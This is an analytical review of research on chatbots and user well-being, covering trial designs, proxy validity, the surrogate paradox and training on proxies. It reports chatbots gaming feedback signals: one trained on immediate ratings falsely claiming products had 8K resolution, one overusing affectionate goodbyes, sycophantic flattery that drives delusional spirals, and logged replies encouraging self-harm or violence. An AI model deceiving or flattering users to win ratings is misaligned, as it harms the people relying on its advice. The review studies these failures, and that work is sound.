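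*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie. The trial had the weakest comparator, a waiting list, but lasted longer. About half of the 486 US students got the app for six weeks, and the rest went on the waiting list. By the sixth week, app users reported more positive feelings, by a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster among app users. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

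Students on a waiting list know that they are missing something, and students with a new app may expect to feel better. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these beliefs from those of the app's content. The app also suggests activities such as nature walks and paying someone a compliment, so the chatbot may not account for all of the improvement. The statistical evidence is also modest. Six of twelve outcomes improved significantly, which is more than chance would usually produce. But the smallest $p$-value was 0.020, and a strict correction for twelve tests requires one below about 0.004, so none of the outcomes would pass.

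The researchers' ties to the product are another reason to want an independent replication. The first two authors are employees and directors of the company that makes the app, and the last author advises it and holds shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflict of interest.

| Trial | Outcome | Comparator | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Combined well-being score | The same chatbot, talking about hobbies | Straight after; two to three weeks later | −0.09, then −0.02 |
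| Heffner and colleagues | Happiness right now | About a minute of writing | Straight after | Higher with the chatbot, mainly on negative topics |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | Other ways of using a chatbot | Over four weeks | No significant effect of the assigned conditions |
| Cachia and colleagues | Feelings, loneliness, symptoms and others | A waiting list | Every two weeks for six weeks | Small gains in positive feelings and loneliness, none in symptoms |

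Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from their different comparison groups. The chatbot compared well with a waiting list or a brief, gloomy piece of writing, but made little difference when the comparison group also used a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues, who compared warm chatbots with cold ones, likewise found no clear difference in health after a month. Some of the disagreement also comes from when the studies measured well-being. The early gap between advice and hobby talk had disappeared within three weeks, and Heffner and colleagues did not ask whether their participants were still happier the next day.

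Comparison groups and timing probably don't fully explain the different results. Flourish is a purpose-built app with students as its users, while GPT-4o is a general chatbot, and the studies also measured different outcomes. A fairer test would randomly assign people with a similar problem to discuss it with a chatbot, chat about a hobby, write for the same length of time or do nothing. Everyone would answer the same questions that evening, after three weeks and after six months.

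Including a group that does nothing also helps researchers avoid mistaking changes over time for effects of the conversation. In their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated exposure than from personalisation. Because every group used the chatbot, the trial can't fully separate the effect of using it from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

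### Well-being as a target for training

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should go beyond measuring users' long-term well-being and offer at least one optional mode trained for it. Developers now train models largely on people's preferences between two replies, and people tend to prefer replies that please them immediately.

The paper's example is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a harmless reply the first time. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the situation, although no single reply was harmful. A rater can't notice this by judging one reply at a time, but could by comparing whole conversations according to how much the user later regrets them.

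Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second comes from a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third comes from surveying users days or weeks later, and favours conversations that ended in more clarity or less regret.

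Well-being measured after the conversation would be a very sparse signal. If two styles of reply differed by 0.05 standard deviations in well-being after three weeks, as the personalised and unpersonalised chatbots did, a developer would need about 6,300 people per style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the developer also measured well-being before the conversation, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.89, about 1,300 people per style would be enough. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and costs almost nothing, so developers have a strong reason to keep using it.

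Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up questions are noisy and could intrude on people's privacy, and propose that users opt in. They respond to the objection that a company would be imposing its own idea of a good life by proposing that users choose between an assistant that does as asked, one that thinks along with them and one that challenges them. Users could also overrule the assistant. They admit that default settings and labels could still steer people.

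A more basic objection is that people care about things other than how they feel. The woman was probably happier before she found out about the debt. If her partner had asked a chatbot whether to confess, keeping quiet might have given them both better well-being scores for months, or permanently if she never found out. Many people would still want to be told. Many also want to make their own choices. Even if women who leave in such cases are happier on average, this one may decide to keep a promise knowing it could make her less happy, and a chatbot that steered her towards the higher score would be overriding her values.

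A correct reply can also hurt. If the woman's name is on the loan, "the lender can come after you for this" will upset her that evening, and her WHO-5 score may be lower three weeks later because she is arguing with the lender. A vague, comforting reply would score better both times. After a year, the honest reply may well score better because it gave her time to act. Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about childbirth and hard exercise, which are painful but can be part of a good life.

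Waiting longer to measure well-being doesn't help when the truth has no practical use. Someone may ask whether doctors could have caught her late mother's cancer earlier. If the honest answer is yes, it may make her sadder for as long as anyone measures her well-being, even though she wanted to know. Anderson and colleagues include more accurate beliefs among long-term outcomes, but the questionnaires they suggest, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, don't measure whether a person's beliefs are true. Training a model on those scores therefore wouldn't reward the honest answer. They also list truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency as separate training targets, with weights that depend on the situation. Somebody has to set those weights, and no well-being score can determine how much sadness is acceptable for the sake of a true answer.

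## Checking whether a proxy tracks the outcome that matters

An evaluator may decide that what matters is how the woman with the hidden debt is doing a year from now, but few can wait a year to judge each version of a chatbot. Most use a proxy, something quicker or easier to measure, such as her mood that evening or a forum's verdict on her story. A proxy is useful only if replies that score better on it also improve the outcome it stands for.

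### Four checks before relying on a proxy

A reliable proxy gives the same person about the same score when nothing has changed. An evaluator can check this by asking people twice, a day or two apart. If their two loneliness ratings correlate at only 0.50, about half of the variation between people is noise. Noise makes real effects look smaller:

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

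A true difference of 0.30 standard deviations (SD) between two groups would show up as 0.21 SD on the unreliable proxy, and the evaluator would need twice as many people to detect it. An unreliable proxy is therefore most misleading when a study reports that a chatbot did no harm.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Even a reliable measure can lack it. *One Lone Item*, by Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues, reports that the most widely used loneliness scales avoid the words "lonely" and "loneliness" because of concerns about bias. They ask instead about related experiences such as lacking companionship, which someone content to live alone might report without feeling lonely. A direct question avoids that problem, but people who are ashamed of being lonely may deny it. A score that changes with something it shouldn't measure is a sign of poor construct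 validity. For example, the Social Sycophancy Scale gives a chatbot a higher total if it merely sounds excited.

A good proxy also responds to a known change in the outcome. People whose partner has just left should, on average, score as lonelier than before. If a loneliness scale doesn't detect that, an unchanged score on it is weak evidence that a chatbot had no effect. A score can also change when nothing relevant has. For example, a trust rating might rise when the same reply appears in a friendlier typeface.

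Finally, proxies for the same outcome should agree. PsyPost describes a survey of six European countries where people who used social chatbots had poorer mental well-being in all six, but the link with loneliness was significant in only four. An evaluator who measured only loneliness in one of the other two countries would have missed the link with poorer well-being. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. An evaluator who treated use and dependence as interchangeable signs of attachment would have missed that they were linked to loneliness in opposite directions.

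Agreement between proxies is stronger evidence when they have different sources of error. If the woman rates both her mood and the chatbot's helpfulness in the same minute, a wish to be polite could raise both ratings. A friend's report that she seems better would add more evidence than her own second rating. Two proxies can also disagree without either being wrong, so the evaluator should decide in advance which ones ought to rise and fall together.

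### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

A proxy can pass all four checks and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a particular chatbot. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades in surrogate outcomes, which are early or easily measured outcomes that stand in for later or harder ones. A cancer trial, for instance, may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Some heart drugs won approval because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors wrongly assumed that the drugs would therefore prevent deaths.

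Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard. A surrogate deserves the name only if a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate is also a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. He expressed this with death rates over time, but a simpler version uses $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the true outcome:

$$P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y\mid S)\neq P(Y)$$

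The equation on the left means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment gives us no more information about the outcome. The condition on the right means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. Prentice also had to rule out cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly.

Suppose the treatment is a reply that flatters the woman by taking her side, the surrogate is her mood that evening, and the outcome is her well-being a year later. Mood is a valid surrogate only if, among women in the same mood, those who read the flattering reply do as well a year later as those who read a more questioning one. If they do worse, the flattering reply affects them in some way other than through mood. In Prentice's example, tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if one of the drugs is toxic enough to kill patients, because the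 toxicity affects survival without acting through the tumour.

A made-up example shows how much damage such a route can do. Suppose a reply style raises mood now by 0.30 SD, and each extra SD of mood adds 0.30 SD to later well-being. The style also makes women less likely to repair the conflict with their partner, which lowers later well-being by 0.15 SD. The total effect on later well-being is

$$0.30\times0.30-0.15=-0.06\ \text{SD}$$

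The proxy improves while the outcome gets worse, a result known as the surrogate paradox. The calculation assumes that the two effects add together, that mood has the same effect at every level and under every style, and that better mood causes later well-being. It also assumes that the 0.15 SD loss excludes any effect through that evening's mood. If the loss from unrepaired conflict were below 0.09 SD, the style would help overall. With the loss at 0.15 SD, the style would have to raise mood by more than 0.50 SD to help overall.

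VanderWeele (2013) warns in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that such paradoxes can arise even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly positively correlated. In the made-up trial, with half the women in each group, mood and later well-being would have a correlation of about 0.29. An evaluator who checked only that correlation would think mood was a reasonable proxy. The trial would need about 175 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in mood, but about 4,400 per group for the same chance of detecting the fall in well-being. A trial of ordinary size would therefore probably report that the style improves mood and has no significant effect on later well-being.

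Comparing women in the same mood would reveal the 0.15 SD loss, but it could also bias the result. Suppose a good night's sleep improves both mood and later well-being. Among women in the same mood, those who read flattery will have slept worse on average, because flattery accounted for part of their good mood. Some of their poorer outcome would then come from worse sleep. Comparing everyone in the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

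The paradox can also arise without a separate harm like unrepaired conflict, if a reply cheers up people who don't benefit from feeling better. Suppose the style raises mood by 0.50 SD in 80% of women, but feeling better lets them put off a difficult conversation, so each extra SD of mood lowers their later well-being by 0.10 SD. In the other 20%, the style lowers mood by 0.50 SD, and each extra SD of mood raises later well-being by 1 SD. On average, the style raises mood by 0.30 SD, and an extra SD of mood raises later well-being by 0.12 SD, yet the style lowers average well-being by 0.14 SD. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) points out that the paradox can occur even in randomised trials, and that the usual definitions of it rely on population measures. A proxy may therefore be wrong for some individuals even if it is right on average.

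*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed students over three surveys and found opposing routes like these. Feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness later, but it also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The study was short and observational, and a stricter version of the statistical model failed to produce a solution, so these associations are not proven to be causal.

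Doctors can measure how well a surrogate works by comparing a treatment's effects on the surrogate with its effects on the outcome that matters. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* makes this comparison for checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The correlation between their effects on survival without the disease getting worse and their effects on overall survival was only 0.42 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.81). Doing the same for chatbots would require many trials that measure both users' mood and their well-being months later.

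Even then, the result would apply only to similar comparisons. Prentice stressed that a surrogate's validity depends on which treatments are being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, mood might be a valid proxy for comparing a short sympathetic reply with a long one, but not for comparing a reply that takes the woman's side with one that questions her account.

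### One study with two measures of loneliness

The same study can reach opposite conclusions depending on which of two reasonable measures it uses. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey. Of these, 50% lived in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Their average age was 40, and 49% were men. Only 979 completed all four surveys, while 466 completed three and 704 completed one or two.

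In each survey, Folk and Dunn asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included companionship, regular social conversation and advice on life decisions, so asking a chatbot whether to leave a partner would count. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year. Folk and Dunn used a single question to measure how emotionally isolated people had felt, and a broader measure for social connection. They also asked about events such as moving home, a break-up, a new relationship or becoming a parent, so that they could account for them.

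| | Single question on emotional isolation | Broader measure of social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse later? | Yes | No significant link |
| Headline an editor might write | "Chatbots make people lonelier" | "Chatbots don't weaken social ties" |

The two columns cover the same people, months and questions about chatbot use, and differ only in how loneliness was measured. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) used the first column to give "a pretty clear no" to the question of whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

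Neither headline is justified. Nobody assigned people to use chatbots more or less, so something else, such as losing a job, may have increased both chatbot use and isolation. The lack of a significant link with social connection also does not show that there was no link.

The difference between the two results may be due to chance. Suppose chatbot use predicted an increase of 0.06 SD in isolation and a decrease of 0.03 SD in connection, each with a standard error of 0.025 SD. Only the first result would be significant. But the two effects would differ in size by 0.03 SD, with a standard error of about 0.035 SD if the errors were independent, so chance could easily explain the difference. Testing two outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. If chatbots had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 10% instead of 5%.

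In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says instead that chatbots would affect feelings of isolation first, because those feelings change more easily than people's stable view of their social lives. That is plausible, but the broader measure can change too. People who had been through a break-up tended to report less social connection four months later, so the measure can detect a large disruption within that time, although it might miss a small one.

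Evaluators should choose the measure that fits their claim. The single question fits "people feel more isolated when they use chatbots more", while the broader measure fits "chatbots are eroding people's relationships". An evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can support either conclusion, so evaluators should record their choice in a plan beforehand and report the results of both measures.

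Experiments can show the direction of cause, though their results differ too. In their 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano found that a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on the social health of 183 people. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a randomly chosen student or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggests that talking to a chatbot can leave people feeling better about the conversation but lonelier. If that is right, a company that used satisfaction with the conversation as a proxy for relief from loneliness would get the direction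 of the effect wrong.

### When developers train on a proxy

A proxy that works for today's chatbots may stop working once developers train new ones to score well on it. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to become less useful when they become targets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern in chatbots, where the true outcome improves at first as training raises the proxy, then gets worse. Typical signs include long, confident answers that score well without helping, and stock phrases such as "Certainly!"

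A proxy's failure is sometimes easy to see. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly on which replies users had marked with a "Love" reaction. Users had often given this reaction to affectionate goodbyes, so the training rewarded goodbyes, though nobody had wanted more of them. The chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with more aggressive training.

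Flattering advice is harder to spot because it looks like good advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied it in a setting where they could measure the true outcome. A chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. It could see all their features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. If the customer needed a television with 8K resolution and bought one without it, the outcome scored −1. Buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

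Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. A larger language model played the customer and gave the ratings. As training went on, the ratings rose while the true outcome fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. They trained a second version on ratings given after the simulated customer had seen how the purchase turned out.

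They then tested both versions on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned whether the product fitted (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who looked only at the top row would have called the two chatbots equally good. With the version trained in hindsight, people who were more satisfied straight away also tended to have better outcomes ($p = 0.0005$), but satisfaction had no significant correlation with the outcome for the version trained on immediate ratings ($p = 0.47$). This is what one would expect if training on immediate ratings had made satisfaction a weaker proxy, although, as with the two measures of loneliness, it doesn't prove that the correlations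 differ.

The experiment used old, small models, and its customers were choosing products for imaginary needs. More importantly, somebody could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but a simulator would have to generate what happens to the woman with the debt after she leaves. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. That would remove a reason to mislead her, but the advice could still be bad. For example, if the simulator predicted that everyone who leaves a partner flourishes, the chatbot would learn to recommend leaving.

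*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot directly on a measure of whether a simulated user felt better. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user, with a personality, a problem and a hidden aim. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the chatbot's reward was the score at the end of the conversation. The training covered 500 scenarios, including interpersonal conflicts and academic stress. The best version of the chatbot, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 79.2 on a test of emotional support, up from 13.3 before training. The share of conversations that failed, ending with a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%.

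By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. On general chat, which was outside the training topics, the score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. Wang and colleagues call the rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score through explicit reasoning steps, but nobody verified that a person felt better or was doing better three months later. The simulator's scores do correlate with established ratings of empathy and of the relationship between two people, but those ratings describe only the conversation.

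The chatbot also had instructions to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, and saying "you did nothing wrong" without grounds could do either. A version of GPT-4o scored 79.9 on the same emotional-support test, while the GPT-4o tested in ELEPHANT often cleared both sides of blame when each described the same conflict. These may be different versions of the model, but a high emotional-support score evidently doesn't rule out siding with whoever the user is.

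To find out whether a proxy still tracks the outcome once developers train on it, an evaluator needs to measure the outcome at several stages of training, using a measure that developers don't train on. The proxy has failed if its score keeps rising while the outcome levels off or falls. A weakening correlation between the two is an earlier warning. Testing with a different grader or simulated user can reveal whether a chatbot has learned one judge's preferences.

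Anderson and colleagues propose that companies use follow-up surveys first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers have validated them. They want companies to repeat the same tests after every major update, because an update could change how readily a chatbot agrees or disagrees.

### A scorecard for the hidden debt

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which style of reply leaves women in this position better off a year later, by their own account. Three available proxies are the forum's verdict on the story, the woman's willingness to talk to her partner, and her WHO-5 well-being score after three months. The grades below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and a validation study could change them.

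| Test | Forum verdict | Willingness to talk to her partner | WHO-5 after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | **Weak** with eight votes, good with 100 | **Unknown**; ask her again two days later | **Fair**; five questions reduce noise, but one bad fortnight can lower the score |
| Construct validity | **Fails**; it records strangers' opinions of one side of the story | **Partial**; talking usually helps to repair a conflict, but can be dangerous if he has threatened her | **Partial**; it covers how she feels, but not whether her beliefs are accurate |
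| Response to a known change | **Untested, easy to test**; blame should fall if the debt paid hospital bills | **Promising**; practising with a chatbot made people likelier to hold a difficult conversation | **Uncertain**; three months may be too early to see the effect of a break-up |
| Agreement with other proxies | **Weak**; voters can't report how she is doing | **Untested**; check whether the conversation took place | **Untested**; compare with a friend's report and with her own score after a year |
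| Stability under training | **Poor**; blaming the absent partner would often match the votes | **Poor**; a chatbot could pressure her into saying yes | **Uncertain**; a chatbot could raise the score by leaving out bad news about the loan |
| Claim it could support | "The chatbot predicts this forum's opinion" | "More women intend to talk to their partner" | "Women felt better three months later" |

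The reliability of the forum's verdict depends on the number of voters. If 60% of the forum blames the partner, a random group of eight voters will lack a majority against him about 41% of the time. With 100 voters, that falls to about 3%. But more voters can't improve the verdict's construct validity, because strangers don't know how her life will turn out.

The "promising" grade for willingness comes from *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (2026), which notes that people are often reluctant to start such conversations. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a tough conversation they needed to have, then half used AI to prepare for it and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Because this result is about what people did, evaluators should count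 actual conversations where possible and use willingness only if it predicts them. They should exclude women whose partners have threatened them, because having the conversation more often may be worse for these women.

The evaluator shouldn't add up the grades, because good marks elsewhere can't make up for a lack of construct validity. A proxy with excellent reliability but no construct validity measures the wrong thing precisely. For the question about the coming year, the WHO-5 is the best of the three because it at least measures how the woman feels after she has had time to act on the advice.

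A single long study could improve the proxy's grade. The evaluator would randomly assign women to one of two reply styles, measure WHO-5 at three months and after a year, and check whether the style that did better at three months still did better at the end. If it did, and women with equal three-month scores fared equally well at the end under both styles, the evaluator could use the three-month score alone in later comparisons of similar styles. Comparing a style that mentions her liability for the loan with one that omits it would need its own year-long study, because the benefit of hearing bad news can take longer than three months to show.

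## What the results allow one to say about harm

Even a proxy that passes every check supports only part of a claim about harm. The claim that flattering chatbots are breaking up couples, for example, has four links, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

| Link | What it would mean for the woman with the hidden debt | Study that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | The chatbot called her partner a manipulator, and the facts she gave didn't justify it | A test of replies against a named reference, such as known facts, a group's judgements or the chatbot's answer to the other side |
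| Influence | She left because of that sentence, and would have stayed if the reply had left it out | An experiment that randomly assigns replies differing only in that feature |
| Damage | She, her partner or their children are worse off than if she had stayed | A randomised trial that lasts long enough and asks the people around her too |
| Frequency | This happens to, say, 5 in every 1,000 people who ask such a question | A random sample of ordinary users that records outcomes as well as conversations |

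People can easily assume, without evidence, that an AI's replies influenced a user's decision. A woman who writes six long messages at two in the morning will probably get long, sympathetic replies, and she may also be close to leaving. Her state that night could explain both the replies and a decision to leave.

A claim about how many people come to harm needs all four links, because the numbers multiply:

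$$\text{people harmed} = N \times m \times r$$

The expected number of people harmed by miscalibrated replies is $N \times m \times r$, where $N$ is the number of people who ask, $m$ is the share who get a miscalibrated reply, and $r$ is the extra risk of harm that such a reply creates. With a million people, $m$ = 25% and $r$ = 2 percentage points, that number is 5,000. If $r$ could be anything from 0 to 2 points, the number could be anything from 0 to 5,000, however precisely someone has measured $m$. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress don't provide $r$ either, since they count signs in conversations, not harm that the replies caused.

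### 391,562 messages from 19 people

The most detailed evidence of severe harm comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families reported it. Some volunteered through a survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists had already written about several of the 19.

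The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the codes to every message. In a check of 560 messages, its codes matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

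After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases according to one passage, or 17% according to another. The lower figure may be a slip, because 16.7% is also the share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence. For messages like these, showing miscalibration doesn't require a subtle reference, because hardly anyone would defend a reply that encourages a killing.

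The most quoted figure, sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, is weaker evidence of miscalibration. Its largest components are messages that gave the user or the conversation some grand significance (37.5%) and messages that summarised what the user had said (36.3%). A summary can be part of a flattering reply, but counsellors also use summaries to show that they have listened.

These percentages don't measure the rate of harm. Moore and colleagues started with people who had been harmed and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so delusions were bound to be common in what remained. They also chose which behaviours to code partly by how often they appeared in these logs. The huge number of messages came from only 19 people, and another 19 could give quite different results.

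A comparison group would help. Suppose flattery dominates the logs of 15 of the 19 harmed users and of 40 out of 100 similar users who came to no harm. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of heavy flattery in the two groups, is

$$\frac{15/4}{40/60}\approx 5.6$$

If flattery dominated 79 of the 100 unharmed users' logs instead, the ratio would be 1.0, and flattery would not distinguish the two groups. Even a ratio of 5.6 would not show whether flattery led to the delusions, because people with grand delusions may prompt a chatbot to flatter them more. It also wouldn't give the rate of harm, because the researchers decide how many people go in each group.

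The study's findings on engagement have the same problem of direction. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who already intended to talk for a long time may have been more likely to turn to romance. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for studies that can show causes. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes a related study of chat logs from people with delusions, in which users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. This makes it less likely that the influence runs only one way, with users bringing their delusions to the chatbot, but the replies were not assigned at random, so the study cannot establish causation.

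Health records come a little closer to giving a rate of harm, because they include patients who weren't recruited for having a bad experience with AI. In *AI and mental health*, Petrova (2026) reports that researchers searched thousands of patients' records and found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. But a chatbot appears in a record only if the patient mentions it and the clinician writes it down, and the patients aren't a sample of chatbot users.

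The 19 logs are good evidence that chatbots have sent dangerous messages to people in crisis, and that such conversations can go on for months. They don't show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot, or how many others have had similar conversations.

### How a rational person could spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, approach the influence link with a mathematical model. A simulated user is unsure whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. It is true, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

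1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each side.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5.
3. It reports one of them. With probability $\pi$ it flatters her, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
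4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Each report multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the direction it points. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, which she reaches after hearing 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones ($1.5^{12}\approx130$). Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

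The experiment included 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery, $\pi$. Catastrophic spirals were very rare when the chatbot never flattered, but happened in half of the conversations when it always did. Even at $\pi=0.1$, they were significantly more common than with no flattery.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the problem without removing it, because the chatbot can still choose which truth to tell. When the user voices the false belief, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it with probability $1-0.6^2=0.64$. When she voices the true one, the chatbot has to report misleading evidence only if both pieces are misleading, with probability $0.4^2=0.16$. If she believes the falsehood with probability $p$, and the chatbot flatters every time, the chance that its next report misleads her is

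$$0.64\,p+0.16\,(1-p)$$

This is above one half when $p$ is greater than about 0.71. Above that value, a chatbot that never lies pushes her away from the truth more often than towards it.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may flatter her and works out how often during the conversation. She spirals far less often, but when flattery is low or moderate, she still spirals more often than with an impartial chatbot. When flattery is high, she notices the constant agreement and stops trusting it.

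Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often these spirals can happen. If a user starts undecided, has a correct picture of how the chatbot behaves and updates correctly, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery she considered possible. The large rates therefore come from the user with the wrong picture of the chatbot. She is "ideal" in that she updates correctly, but she trusts a source that she shouldn't. A rate of 1% could still affect very many people if the model described real users.

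Nobody knows how well the simulation represents real users. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend on them. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, never takes a break to reconsider, and treats each report as new evidence. Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user an upper limit on how well people could resist the chatbot's influence. That seems too strong, because a less rational person who talks to her sister between conversations may resist better than a perfect reasoner who has no one else to ask.

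The model also applies only to claims that are true or false. It could apply to "he is hiding another debt", but not to "I am right to leave", which has no correct answer for her to drift away from. The model does establish that flattery can be enough to produce a delusional spiral in someone who reasons carefully, which undermines the idea that only gullible people are at risk. It contains no human data, so "cause" in the paper's title refers to what happens in the simulation.

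### Confiding in a companion and feeling worse

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied real users but did not control what happened to them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), the author version of their August 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a survey of 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. The participants answered questions about their well-being, their friends and how they used the chatbots, and 237 also shared their chat histories.

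People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used them for other purposes. Among people who mainly wanted entertainment or information, those who disclosed more to chatbots had slightly higher well-being, with a coefficient of +0.08. Among companionship users, those who disclosed more had lower well-being, with a coefficient of 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30.

Only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, gave companionship as their main use, so the −0.30 depends on a small group. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationship with a chatbot, disclosure made a smaller difference, which was not significant. The corresponding model using chat histories produced no solution.

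The bigger difficulty is that a single survey can't show whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first. Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, people who were already unhappy might be more likely to turn to them for company, and the unhappiest might confide the most. Among people who chat for fun, disclosing a lot might just be a sign of enthusiasm. A survey would then find roughly the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, and they offer this explanation themselves.

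The conversations give this account some support. Of those with high disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Some users wrote about troubles that began long before they opened the app, such as childhood trauma or foster parents who had called them bad. But the opposite can also be true, if people feel worse after confiding in a chatbot and then confide more.

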